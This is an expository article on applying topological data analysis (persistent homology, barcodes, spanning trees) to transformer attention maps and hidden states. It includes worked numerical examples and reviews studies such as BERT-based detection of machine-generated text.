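# Topological data analysis of transformer attention maps and hidden states across layers

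## What is measured: attention maps, hidden states and the shape of data

Topological data analysis is a family of methods for describing the shape of a dataset. It borrows from algebraic topology, which studies the properties a shape keeps when it is bent or stretched, such as its number of separate pieces, loops and hollow cavities. In the past few years, researchers have applied these methods to transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models. A transformer processes text in a series of steps called layers, and each layer produces tables of numbers too large for anyone to read. Researchers hope that the shape of these numbers changes in an orderly way from the first layer to the last, and that the changes reveal something about how the model works.

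### How a transformer processes text

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A token's vector at the output of a layer is its hidden state at that layer. The original transformer, built for translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), had stacks of six layers and vectors of 512 numbers. Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

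In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and then a small feed-forward network processes each token separately. Each step adds its result to the vector it received, which is called a "residual connection", so a hidden state accumulates changes from layer to layer. The hidden state keeps the same number of dimensions throughout, which makes it possible to compare layers.

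The attention step consists of several heads working in parallel. From each incoming hidden state a head computes a query, a key and a value, three shorter vectors that depend on matrices learned in training. It then takes the dot product of the query of token i with the key of every token j, which gives a score for each pair. With the queries stacked as the rows of a matrix Q and the keys as the rows of a matrix K, the calculation is

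$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\mathsf{T}}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where d_k is the length of a key. The division stops the scores from growing so large that training stalls. The softmax function works on one row at a time: it takes the exponential of every score in the row and divides by the row's total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. All the weights in a row are positive and they sum to 1.

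The matrix A is the head's attention map. The head's output for token i is the average of all the value vectors, weighted by row i of A, so entry (i, j) is the weight on token j's value vector. The map contains only these weights and not the value vectors themselves, so two sentences with quite different meanings can have almost the same map.

Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads in each layer. The standard version of BERT, a 2018 Google model studied in much of the topological work on attention, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a single sentence yields 144 attention maps. In BERT, each token can draw on tokens to its left and right. Models that generate text, such as GPT and Llama, must predict the next token from the earlier ones alone. They use a mask that sets the score for every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero. The first token can therefore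 draw only on itself, and only the last token can draw on the whole text.

### One graph for each head, one cloud for each layer

Attention maps and hidden states call for different treatment, because they are different kinds of data.

An attention map can naturally be read as a graph, a set of points (vertices) with links (edges) between some of them. The vertices are tokens, and each edge carries an attention weight. Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues (2021) say they were the first to apply topological data analysis to such graphs, in *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*. Attention has a direction, since token i may give token j a large weight while j gives little weight to i. Most topological methods need undirected edges, and a common solution is to keep the larger of the two weights. Each head produces one graph per input text, and the graph's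 vertices have no position in space.

Each hidden state has a position in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the hidden states at one layer form a point cloud with a distance between every two points. The researcher has to decide which points to include. One option is all the tokens of a single text. *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models* (Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the last token of each of several hundred prompts, on the grounds that the last token carries information about the whole prompt. This gives one cloud for each layer, in which every point represents an entire prompt. Because the model processed the prompts separately, a loop in such a cloud shows how the model arranges many inputs relative to each other, and no single run of the model contains it.

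Measurements on an attention graph describe a particular text, so a classifier can use them to sort texts, while those on a cloud of last tokens describe a model together with a batch of inputs. *Topological Attribution Distance (TAD)* (2026), a paper on analyzing incident logs, identifies the reliance on last tokens and on batches as a limitation of earlier work on adversarial inputs.

A study can also combine the two kinds of data. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) flattens each head's attention map into one long vector and treats the heads of the last 15 layers as a point cloud. Each point represents a head, and a cluster is a group of heads with similar maps. Readers of a study on "the topology of attention" therefore need to check what its points represent.

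The literature on the topology of attention maps and hidden states is small. *Exploring the Potential of Topological Data Analysis for Explainable Large Language Models* (Sekuloski, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2026) is a scoping review of work published between January 2018 and August 2025. It covers 26 studies, selected from 451 records, including 241 duplicates. Its thematic table covers 21 of these studies and lists six under attention maps and seven under latent representations, which include hidden states and other internal vectors. The rest concern robustness, training and visualisation. The division is rough. For example, the review's text discusses *The Topological BERT* (Perez and Reinauer, 2022) as a study of attention, but its table lists the paper under embeddings. The review also admitted only studies with some link to interpretability, and it includes a few on networks that are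 not transformers. Work published since the search ended includes *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability* (2026).

### From a ring of points to a barcode

A computer stores eight points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 as eight separate pairs of coordinates, with no record that they form a ring. We can recover the ring by choosing a threshold distance and drawing an edge between any two points within that distance of each other.

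With a threshold near zero, there are no edges and the eight points are separate pieces. At 0.77, the distance between neighbours, eight edges appear at once and join the points into a single loop. At 1.41, each point also reaches its second neighbours on either side, which produces a band of thin triangles around the rim but leaves the middle open. At 1.85, each point reaches its third neighbours, some triangles stretch across the centre, and the hole disappears.

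Three edges joined in a triangle enclose a hole, which disappears if we adopt the convention that the triangle is solid. Topology builds shapes from simplices: points, edges, solid triangles, solid tetrahedra, and their counterparts in higher dimensions. A simplicial complex is a collection of simplices that fit together along their faces. To form the clique complex of a graph, we fill in every group of vertices that are all joined to one another, so three such vertices form a solid triangle and four form a solid tetrahedron.

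The Betti number β0 is the number of connected components, β1 the number of independent unfilled loops, and β2 the number of enclosed cavities. For the ring, β0 falls from 8 to 1 and β1 rises from 0 to 1 at a threshold of 0.77. At 1.85, β1 returns to 0.

Filling in triangles can greatly reduce β1. On a bare graph, with no triangles filled, β1 equals the number of edges minus the number of vertices plus the number of components. At a threshold of 1.41 the ring has 16 edges, so the bare graph has 16 − 8 + 1 = 9 loops, while the clique complex has one. Some studies of attention graphs report Betti numbers of the bare graph, so their loop counts are not comparable with those of studies that fill in triangles.

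Building the clique complex at every threshold gives the Vietoris–Rips construction. *Persistence and Topological Complexity* (2025) defines a finite set of points as a simplex at scale t exactly when its diameter, the largest distance between any two of its points, is less than t. Other texts also allow a diameter equal to t, which makes no practical difference. The construction needs only pairwise distances, not coordinates. As t grows, the complex gains simplices and loses none, and this growing sequence of complexes is called a filtration.

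Persistent homology follows each feature through the filtration and records where it appears, its birth, and where it disappears, its death. The barcode lists these intervals, with one bar for each feature. H0 refers to the bars of components and H1 to the bars of loops. The ring's H0 barcode has eight bars that start at zero. Seven end at 0.77, where pieces merge, and one never ends because one piece always remains. Its H1 barcode has a single bar from 0.77 to 1.85. The lengths of the finite H0 bars are the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the smallest total length that joins all the points. Nearly all the studies in the review by Sekuloski and colleagues stop at H0 and H1, partly because the computation required rises steeply with the number of points.

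Recording the whole sweep is useful because real data rarely have a sensible threshold like the one that shows the ring. Kushnareva and colleagues illustrate this with one head in BERT's first layer, applied to the sentence "I love you". BERT adds a marker token at each end, so the graph has five vertices. When edges of weight below 0.2 are left out, the graph has six edges, one component and two loops. A higher threshold removes more of the weak edges, which breaks both loops and leaves two components. When the last edge is removed, there are five components. One, two and five are all correct counts of the graph's pieces, and no principle favours one of them. The barcode avoids the choice by recording the components and loops at every threshold.

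In this example, edges drop out as the threshold rises, whereas in the ring they are added, because a large attention weight means a strong link and a large distance means a weak one. Treating strong attention as a short distance makes both sweeps add the strongest links first. This step is easy to overlook. *Vulnerability Detection via Topological Analysis of Attention Maps* (Snopov and Golubinsky, 2024) describes graphs in which an edge appears once the threshold exceeds the attention weights in both directions. Under that description, the weakest links enter first.

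### What stability does and does not guarantee

Hidden states shift a little with numerical precision, and a trivial change to a prompt alters every attention weight slightly. The stability theorem guarantees that such small changes alter a barcode only slightly. Barcodes would be of little use without this guarantee, and most papers in the field appeal to it.

The bottleneck distance compares two barcodes by pairing their bars so that the largest mismatch between paired endpoints is as small as possible. A bar may stay unpaired, which counts as a mismatch of half its length. *Effective data reduction algorithm for topological data analysis* (2023) describes two barcodes as close when, apart from short bars, the endpoints of the matching long bars are close.

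*Time-inhomogeneous diffusion geometry and topology* (2022) recalls the general theorem that, for two filtrations of the same complex, the bottleneck distance between their barcodes is at most the largest change in the value at which any simplex enters. In the Vietoris–Rips construction, a simplex enters when its longest edge does, so if no pairwise distance changes by more than δ, no simplex enters more than δ earlier or later, and no bar end moves by more than δ. The same reasoning covers attention graphs, even though attention weights do not behave like ordinary distances (a detour through a third token can be "shorter" than the direct link). *Persistence stability for geometric complexes* (2012) gives a version for point clouds with different numbers of points. As *Persistent Entropy for Separating Topological Features from Noise in Vietoris-Rips Complexes* (2017) writes it, the bound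 is the largest discrepancy in pairwise distances under the best possible matching of the points.

Suppose each point in the ring moves by at most 0.05. Every distance then changes by at most 0.1. The long H1 bar must begin between 0.67 and 0.87 and end between 1.75 and 1.95, so the loop is still detected. Any new bars are at most 0.2 long.

This is a strong result about barcodes, but it does not extend to a Betti number at a fixed threshold, although Sekuloski and colleagues write that summaries computed from barcodes, including Betti curves (the Betti number plotted against the threshold), inherit the same robustness. At a threshold of 0.765, just below the distance between neighbours, the ring has a β0 of 8. If the ring shrinks by a thousandth, β0 drops to 1, even though no bar end moves by more than 0.002.

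The theorem implies that a small disturbance could produce a short bar but not a long one. It does not imply that a long bar is meaningful, though many papers assume it is. Snopov and Golubinsky take long-lived features to reflect stable processes in the attention heads and short-lived ones to be prone to noise, and *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* states that persistent features reflect genuine structure. But a feature can be robust and still uninteresting. For example, adding one stray point to the ring, ten units from the centre and in line with one of the eight existing points, makes the longest finite bar in the barcode an H0 bar of length 9.

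Determining whether a bar reflects something about language processing requires a statistical comparison, for example with barcodes from shuffled or random data. For differences between groups of inputs, Sekuloski and colleagues recommend permutation tests, which repeatedly shuffle the group labels and check how often chance alone gives a difference as large as the observed one. They report that few of the studies they reviewed used such tests.

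The theorem also does not cover the choice of distance. Hidden states tend to concentrate in a few directions of their space, so some researchers replace Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which compares directions and ignores the lengths of vectors. Switching can change the barcode completely, since it is not a small perturbation. Comparing layers raises a related problem. If the hidden states at layer 20 had the same arrangement as those at layer 10 but were twice as long, every Euclidean bar would double in length, so raw bar lengths would differ between the layers even though the shape was the same.

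### The hypothesis of phases

All the layers of a transformer have the same architecture and differ only in their learned weights. Any division of labour between early and late layers must therefore emerge in training, and researchers can only look for it in the trained model.

Earlier geometric studies cited by Gardinazzi and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of hidden states, roughly the number of directions in which a cloud of points varies locally. Those studies found a spike in the middle layers and linked it to the appearance of syntactic and semantic abstraction. Gardinazzi and colleagues propose four phases, a word they prefer to the more usual "stage" because they see the process as continuous. In the early layers, prompts change their relative positions rapidly. In the middle layers, they settle into lasting relations, and a period of smaller adjustments follows. In the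 last few layers, the positions change sharply again as the model prepares its output.

Their evidence comes from zigzag persistence, a variant of persistent homology that sweeps over layer number instead of distance. A short bar, which may be noise in an ordinary barcode, here indicates that the points changed neighbours within a few layers, which is the kind of change the method is meant to detect.

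Phases in attention are harder to define because each layer contains many heads with different patterns, so no single graph represents the layer. Sekuloski and colleagues describe averaging Betti curves over all heads and all layers as a common strategy. This may give a steadier summary of a model, but it removes the differences between layers that are needed to identify phases.

Phases are also too easy to find, because almost any quantity plotted over 32 layers will rise somewhere and fall somewhere, and an observer can divide the curve into phases afterwards. The evidence for phases is stronger if the breaks fall at similar depths in other models and on other texts, and if they match a difference in behaviour, such as how much accuracy a model loses when someone removes the layers of one phase rather than another. Even then, topology may not be necessary. Intrinsic dimension, the similarity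 between successive layers and simple statistics of the attention weights all take less computation than barcodes. The case for topological methods depends on whether loops and components reveal something about depth that these simpler measures miss.

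## From an attention map to topological features

A classifier needs the same number of inputs for every text, but an attention map grows with the text. Each head produces a 10-by-10 table for a sentence of 10 tokens and a 50-by-50 table for a sentence of 50. Topological features reduce a table of any size to a fixed-length list of numbers. Most studies compute these features in similar steps, and the details of each step affect what information the features can capture.

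Consider a head that produces this map for four tokens:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.6 & 0.1 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.15 & 0.5 & 0.05 \\ 0.1 & 0.2 & 0.3 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.05 & 0.3 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}$$

Row 1 holds the weights of token 1: nothing on itself, 0.6 on token 2, 0.1 on token 3 and 0.3 on token 4.

### From weights to distances

Language models usually process texts in batches, and the software adds dummy tokens, called padding, to the shorter texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. Padding has to be removed before the graph is built, because each padding token would otherwise become a vertex and add a bar to the barcode. In *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability*, Saeed AlMarri deletes the rows and columns of padding, keeps the marker tokens that BERT adds to every sentence, and rescales each row to sum to 1.

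An edge joins two different vertices, so the graph omits the weight a token puts on itself. In the example, the diagonal entries 0.15, 0.3 and 0.45 drop out. They still affect the graph indirectly, since token 4 puts 0.45 of its weight on itself and has only 0.55 left for the others. In *CodeTD*, Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) use attention maps to predict whether generated code is correct. They give their classifier the average self-attention as a separate feature because the edges omit it.

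The next step is to make the map symmetric. Tokens 1 and 2 have a weight of 0.6 in one direction and 0.3 in the other, so the maximum is 0.6 and the average is 0.45. Kushnareva and colleagues use the maximum, as do Snopov and Golubinsky. *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (Cherniavskii, Tulchinskii and colleagues, 2022) also uses the maximum, while AlMarri uses the average. In models that generate text, the mask leaves only one of the two weights above zero, so the maximum keeps that weight and the average halves it.

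Perez and Reinauer (2022), in *The Topological BERT*, tried the maximum, minimum, average and product of the two weights on four text classification tasks. No rule was best on all four, and they conclude that the choice is not crucial, but in their results the product did far worse than the other rules on movie reviews. One possible reason is that the product of two small weights is much smaller than either. In the example, the products range from 0.0025 to 0.18, which crowds all the edges into a narrow band. The reviews average 88 tokens, so their weights are already small before they are multiplied.

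The last step in preparing the map is to replace each weight w with the distance 1 − w, so that strong links are short. With symmetrisation by maximum, the example has these six edges:

| Tokens joined | Weight | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

A symmetrised attention matrix cannot always be read as distances between points in Euclidean space, although Snopov and Golubinsky write that it can. If tokens 1 and 3 each put a weight of 0.9 on token 2, both are at most 0.1 away from token 2 but at least 0.9 away from each other, which is impossible for three points in Euclidean space. Computing the barcode does not require the distances to be Euclidean.

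### Two ways to count loops

Now the threshold rises from 0 to 1, and each edge enters when the threshold reaches its distance.

| Threshold | Edges so far | Components (β0) | β1, plain graph | β1, clique complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

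Four H0 bars start at 0. Three end at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the fourth never ends. At 0.7, the edge between tokens 1 and 4 closes a square. At 0.9, when edges of weight 0.1 are added, the edge between tokens 1 and 3 cuts the square into two triangles.

The plain graph now has β1 = 5 − 4 + 1 = 2, with one loop around each triangle. The clique complex fills in both triangles, so it has no loops left (β1 = 0), and its H1 barcode is a single bar from 0.7 to 0.9.

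In the plain graph, β1 contains little information about the loops themselves, because it depends only on the number of edges once we know the number of tokens and components. When every edge is present, it equals (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 for n tokens, which is 3 in the example and 8,001 for 128 tokens. A high value means that many weights lie above the cut-off. In the clique complex, a loop requires at least four tokens in a ring whose links across the middle are weaker than the links around it.

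Both versions appear in the literature, sometimes within one study. Kushnareva and colleagues use the plain graph to count loops at fixed thresholds, and the clique complex to compute barcodes with the program Ripser++. Perez and Reinauer also use both, calling the plain version "Ordinary" and the version with solid triangles "MultiDim". In the plain version a loop never ends once it has appeared, so they cut off all its bars at 1. *What are you sinking?* (2025) tracks β0 and β1 from layer to layer by applying Ripser, a related program, to one minus the attention matrix. Ripser fills in triangles, so the paper's β1 is that of the clique complex.

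Kushnareva, Piontkovski and Piontkovskaya (2022) point out in *Betti numbers of attention graphs is all you really need* that the plain graph's Betti numbers at all thresholds determine its whole barcode. All H0 bars start at 0, so a drop in β0 gives the number of bars that end at that threshold. H1 bars never end, so any rise in β1 is the number of new ones. This doesn't hold for the clique complex, where a β1 of 1 at two successive thresholds could come from one lasting loop or from one loop replacing another. Even for the plain graph, the argument requires the Betti numbers at every edge weight, and the paper's experiments use only six thresholds.

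### The component bars and the spanning tree

The proof that the finite H0 bars match the minimum spanning tree is short. Kruskal's algorithm, a standard way to find the tree, goes through the edges from shortest to longest and keeps an edge only if it joins two pieces that are still separate.

The threshold sweep selects the same edges. Each token begins as a separate component at distance 0. If an edge of length d joins two different components, they merge and one H0 bar ends at d. If both ends already lie in the same component, H0 does not change. Turning n components into one takes n − 1 mergers, and a merging edge never closes a cycle. The merging edges therefore form a spanning tree T, and their lengths equal those of the finite bars.

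No other spanning tree is shorter than T. *Fibers of point cloud persistence* (2024) proves this by comparing trees edge by edge. Let T′ be any other spanning tree and t any threshold. A graph with n vertices, c components and no cycles has n − c edges. The edges of T up to length t produce the same β0(t) components as the full graph does at t, so T has n − β0(t) such edges. The edges of T′ up to length t are only some of those in the full graph, so they leave at least β0(t) components, and T′ has at most n − β0(t) such edges. T therefore has at least as many edges as T′ up to every threshold, so for every k, the k-th shortest edge of T is no longer than the k-th shortest edge of T′. Adding up the edge lengths shows that T has the smallest possible total.

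The same comparison shows that ties don't affect the bars. If T′ has the same total length as T, their sorted edge lengths must match, so every minimum spanning tree gives the same bars. *TopoSteer* (2026) makes this point for hidden states, and it also applies to attention. If we symmetrise the example by the minimum instead, edges 2–3 and 1–4 both have a distance of 0.8. Either could complete the tree, and the bars end at 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8 whichever we choose.

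Filling in triangles never joins two separate components, so the H0 bars are the same for the plain graph and the clique complex. The scale of the bars can differ between papers. *Topological Residual Asymmetry for Bivariate Causal Direction* (2026) grows a ball around each point and measures its radius, so its bars end at half the edge lengths.

Short distances correspond to large weights, so the minimum spanning tree of the distances is the maximum spanning tree of the weights. If M is the total weight of that tree, the lengths of the finite H0 bars add up to n − 1 − M. In the example, M is 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.5, and the bars add up to 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Kushnareva and colleagues, who use texts of up to 128 tokens, give the sum as 128 − M. With 128 tokens there are only 127 finite bars, so their formula appears to count the infinite bar as having length 1.

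H0 features thus summarise a small subset of the attention weights. A symmetrised map of 128 tokens has 8,128 edges, but only 127 of them affect the H0 barcode.

### Three families of features

Kushnareva and colleagues turn each head's map into features of three kinds.

They first count features at fixed thresholds. At each threshold, they discard the weights below it and compute β0 and β1 of the undirected graph. They also count the edges, strongly connected components and simple directed cycles in a directed version of the graph. A strongly connected component is a group of tokens in which a path along the arrows leads from each token to every other. A simple directed cycle follows the arrows back to its start without visiting any other token twice.

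A directed graph keeps information that the undirected graph loses. It has an arrow from each token to the other tokens it attends to, ignoring self-attention. At a cut-off of 0.25, the example has six arrows: from 1 to 2 and 4, from 2 to 1 and 3, from 3 to 4, and from 4 to 3. The undirected graph is a single component with one loop. In the directed graph, no path leads from tokens 3 and 4 back to tokens 1 and 2, so there are two strongly connected components, and the only cycles are between 1 and 2 and between 3 and 4. Lowering the cut-off to 0.15 adds arrows from 3 to 2 and from 4 to 1. This leaves the undirected graph unchanged, but the directed graph becomes one strongly connected component and its number of cycles rises from two to six.

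Kushnareva, Piontkovski and Piontkovskaya keep only β0 and β1. With six thresholds and BERT's 144 heads, this gives 1,728 numbers for each text, whatever its length.

The second family summarises the H0 and H1 barcodes. It includes the number of bars, the sum, mean and variance of their lengths, the birth and death of the longest finite bar, and the number of bars that start or end before or after a given threshold. It also includes the entropy of the barcode. If bar i has length ℓᵢ and all the bars together have length L, then

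$$E = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\ell_i}{L}$$

Entropy is highest when all bars have the same length and low when one bar makes up most of the total. The H0 bar lengths in the example have a sum of 1.5, a mean of 0.5 and an entropy of 1.085, close to the maximum of 1.099 for three bars. The single H1 bar has an entropy of 0.

Later studies use different summaries. Snopov and Golubinsky use five for each of H0 and H1. AlMarri uses only H0 and takes ten summaries per head, five of them quantiles, which gives 1,440 features for BERT. Perez and Reinauer convert barcodes into small pictures called persistence images. They plot each bar as a point, with its birth on one axis and its death on the other, blur the points, and add up the result in each cell of a grid. In the plain version, each sentence becomes a stack of 288 images, two per head, and they pass this stack to a type of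 neural network normally used for pictures.

Neither of these two families depends on a token's position in the sentence, so renumbering the tokens changes none of the counts or bars. The H0 barcode also omits the shape of the spanning tree. Cherniavskii and colleagues illustrate two shapes with the sentence "There is snowing today." In one head of BERT's first layer, each token attends mostly to the next, and the tree is a chain. In a head of the ninth layer, the tokens attend to the marker at the end of the sentence, and the tree is a star. The barcodes of these two heads differ because their weights differ. If every link in both trees had the same weight, their H0 barcodes would be identical.

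The third family can tell them apart. Kushnareva and colleagues measure how far a thresholded map lies from several fixed patterns that earlier research had found in BERT. In these patterns, every token attends to the previous token, the next token, the marker at the start, the separator marker or the punctuation marks. Let A and A′ be the tables of zeros and ones for the graph and the pattern, and E and E′ their sets of edges. The distance is

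$$d(\Gamma,\Gamma') = \frac{\lVert A-A'\rVert_F}{\sqrt{\lVert A\rVert_F^2+\lVert A'\rVert_F^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{|E\,\triangle\,E'|}{|E|+|E'|}}$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and E △ E′ contains the edges that belong to one graph but not the other. The distance is 0 if the graphs are identical and 1 if they share no edge.

At a cut-off of 0.25, the example graph has six arrows, including all three in the next-token pattern (1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4). The other three arrows give a distance of √(3/9), or 0.58. The graph shares only two arrows with the previous-token pattern, and five appear in one but not the other, so the distance is √(5/9), or 0.75. These distances depend on the direction of attention and the order of the tokens. They don't involve components or loops, so good results from a classifier that uses all three families are not necessarily due to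 topology.

The barcode computation identifies which tokens each edge of the spanning tree joins, but the usual summaries discard this information. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), a comparison of vision and language models, keeps the tree's edges and measures how much the trees of two models overlap. The same method could compare attention graphs from two texts if the texts' tokens correspond.

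### Sentence length in the barcode

A text with n tokens has n − 1 finite H0 bars, so the mean bar length is the sum divided by n − 1. AlMarri turns this around: whenever the sum is above zero,

$$n = 1 + \frac{\text{sum of bar lengths}}{\text{mean bar length}}$$

In the example, 1 + 1.5/0.5 = 4. Any feature list with both the sum and the mean therefore determines the exact length of the text, and a list with the number of H0 bars gives it directly.

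This does not prove that a classifier uses text length. AlMarri notes that a linear classifier adds up weighted features and cannot divide one by another. But the total bar length alone can still be a good guide to text length. If each of n tokens spreads its attention evenly, every bar has length 1 − 1/n and the total is (n − 1)²/n, which is 8.1 for 10 tokens and about 18 for 20.

Voronkova and colleagues divide their topological features by the number of tokens to make texts of different lengths comparable. Controlling for length matters because longer tasks and longer solutions in their data are less often correct. Division may not be enough, though, because each row of an attention map sums to 1, so weights tend to shrink and distances tend to rise as the text grows. With evenly spread attention, the H0 total divided by the number of tokens still rises from 0.81 for 10 tokens to 0.90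 for 20. A fairer test would compare texts of the same length or check how well length alone predicts correctness.

### Direction lost in symmetrisation

AlMarri's second observation concerns symmetrisation by averaging, which can turn different attention maps into the same graph. Suppose the four tokens of the example form a ring, and each token moves 0.1 of its attention from the token before it to the token after it. Token 1, for instance, puts 0.1 more on token 2 and 0.1 less on token 4. The rows become (0, 0.7, 0.1, 0.2), (0.2, 0.15, 0.6, 0.05), (0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.05, 0.2, 0.45), and each still sums to 1. Between each pair of neighbours, one weight rises by 0.1 and the other falls by 0.1, so their average stays the same. The averaged graph is therefore unchanged, as is every feature computed from it.

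In general, let P be the attention map and K a table of changes in which every row sums to zero and each entry is the negative of its mirror image, so that Kᵀ = −K. If P + K has no negative entries, it is a valid attention map, and

$$(P+K)+(P+K)^{\mathsf{T}} = P+P^{\mathsf{T}}$$

The averages are therefore identical, but a simple statistic, the mean absolute difference between the two weights of each pair, detects the change. In AlMarri's example of three tokens with equal weights, this difference rises from zero as soon as the circulation starts, while all the finite bars stay at 2/3.

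With the maximum, by contrast, the circulation changes the H0 bars in the four-token example from 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. But the maximum doesn't depend on the smaller weight in each pair. If token 2 moved its whole weight of 0.3 on token 1 to itself, the graph would stay the same, because the weight of 0.6 in the other direction determines the edge. The average would change. Studies that use different rules can therefore miss different changes in the attention weights.

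Neither the maximum nor the average shows which way attention runs, because both stay the same if we swap the two weights in every pair. Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) prove in *Self-Attention as Transport* that measures based on the singular values of a normalised attention map have a similar limit, as they cannot distinguish the map from its mirror image. The undirected barcodes have this limit for a simpler reason, since taking the maximum or average removes the direction before the sweep begins.

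Some constructions keep the direction of each edge. In a directed clique complex, three arrows are filled in as a triangle only if they do not form a cycle, so a cycle of attention among three tokens can leave an open loop. *Persistent Path Homology of Directed Networks* (2017) cites a proof that barcodes built from such complexes are also stable under small changes. But directed methods can give different results on the same network. *Preserving Orientation and Transition Order in Transition Network Analysis* (2026) studies networks of transitions between states such as "plan" and "consensus". Symmetrising by the maximum erased a two-way link and a directed three-cycle, while a directed clique complex kept both. Regular path homology, another directed method, found no loops at any threshold.

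How much the loss of direction matters for attention maps is less clear. Perez and Reinauer tested a directed clique complex on one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, and it did about as well as the undirected graph. They suspect that differences in the scale of its persistence images may have hurt its performance. Dahlem and colleagues find that the symmetric part of attention carries most of the signal about hallucination in models that generate text. *Attention Graphons* (2026) reports that symmetrising loses little information, but it studies transformers that process graphs and uses their attention scores before the softmax. These results suggest that the loss is often small, but direction may still matter for some tasks. Counting directed edges or measuring asymmetry is an easy way to check.

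### Computing costs

Most of these features take little computation. Kushnareva and colleagues note that the threshold counts, except for the count of simple cycles, take time proportional to the number of edges. Both the number of edges and the computation in BERT's attention step grow with the square of the text length, so these features do not change how the total computation grows. They also describe the H0 barcode and the pattern distances as quick to compute. A spanning tree is enough for H0, and AlMarri computes it with Prim's algorithm, which grows a tree outward from one vertex. On 140 artificial matrices, Prim's algorithm gave the same bars as Kruskal's algorithm.

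Simple directed cycles take a lot of computation because there can be so many. If every token has an arrow to every other, four tokens have 20 cycles and ten tokens have more than 1.1 million. A high cut-off removes most arrows and keeps the number of cycles manageable, but a low one may not.

H1 barcodes take a lot of computation because the algorithm has to consider triangles. For each attention head, a text of 128 tokens has 8,128 edges and 341,376 triangles, and one of 1,000 tokens has about 166 million triangles. Kushnareva and colleagues report that leaving out the H1 features and the simple cycles saves a good deal of time and reduces accuracy only slightly.

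Perez and Reinauer timed their whole procedure, from input sentence to predicted class. It takes about twice as long as BERT's own prediction with the plain graph, 20 times as long with solid triangles added, and 70 times as long with the directed version. They attribute the bottleneck to the step that turns barcodes into images, which ran only on a CPU, so better software might reduce these ratios.

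The computation required has limited researchers to short texts. Snopov and Golubinsky used only code samples shorter than 150 tokens, and Perez and Reinauer used only movie reviews of up to 128 tokens. Kushnareva and colleagues cut every text to 128 tokens, although the news articles in their data were much longer.

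## What attention topology shows by layer and head in encoder models

The first studies of attention topology, from 2021 to 2023, used BERT and similar encoders, which process a whole text at once and do not generate text. These models are small by current standards, but later studies of attention graphs still reuse much of the method. Researchers compute topological features for every head and train a linear classifier on them to predict some property of the text. They usually compare the result with either a frozen or a fine-tuned BERT. A frozen BERT keeps its original weights, and researchers train only a small classifier on its output vector. A fine-tuned BERT is trained further on the task, which changes its weights.

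An accurate classifier shows that the features contain information about the property. Researchers often also assign functions to heads, for instance by calling a head syntactic because its features have large weights in the classifier. Assigning a function this way needs more evidence, especially if they chose the heads on the same data they used for testing.

### Human and machine text

Kushnareva and colleagues used the features to distinguish human-written from machine-generated texts in three datasets. The first pairs web texts with the output of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model with 117 million parameters. The second pairs Amazon product reviews with reviews from the largest GPT-2, and the third pairs news articles with articles from GROVER, a news generator. Humans wrote half of the texts, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. The table shows percentage accuracy on the test texts.

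| Input to the classifier | Web texts | Reviews | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of words and word pairs | 68.1 | 54.2 | 56.9 |
| Frozen BERT | 77.4 | 54.4 | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 88.7 | 60.1 | 62.9 |
| Graph counts at fixed thresholds | 86.9 | 59.6 | 63.0 |
| Barcode features | 84.2 | 60.3 | 61.5 |
| Distances to attention patterns | 85.4 | 61.0 | 62.3 |
| All three families of features | 87.7 | 61.1 | 63.6 |

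The full set of features beats frozen BERT by 7 to 10 points and comes within one point of fine-tuned BERT on every dataset. With 5,000 to 8,000 test texts, each score has a standard error of about half a point, so the small differences from fine-tuned BERT could be due to chance. On reviews and news, no method does much better than guessing.

The attention maps clearly contain information that a linear classifier cannot get from frozen BERT's output vector. It is less clear whether topology is needed to extract it, because the distances to attention patterns, which involve no components or loops, are the best single feature family on reviews and are within 1.5 points of the best on the other two datasets.

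The strongest evidence for topology is that the sum of the H0 bar lengths alone reaches 82% on the web texts. In several heads of layers 7 to 9, human texts tend to have smaller sums, so their spanning trees contain heavier links, while attention in machine texts is spread more evenly. Text length is an unlikely cause, since the cut at 128 tokens limits the differences and the machine texts were shorter on average, which would lower their sums. Odd words are a more plausible cause, because GPT-2 sampled each token from its full range of predictions and so regularly produced unlikely ones. The machine texts also have a vocabulary more than twice as large as the human texts.

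Kushnareva and colleagues also trained detectors on text from GPT-2 Small and tested them on text from the three larger GPT-2 models. The classifier that used the threshold counts lost less accuracy than the other detectors, including fine-tuned BERT. This shows transfer across model sizes, but all four generators belong to one family and used the same sampling method, so the result might not hold for other families or current models.

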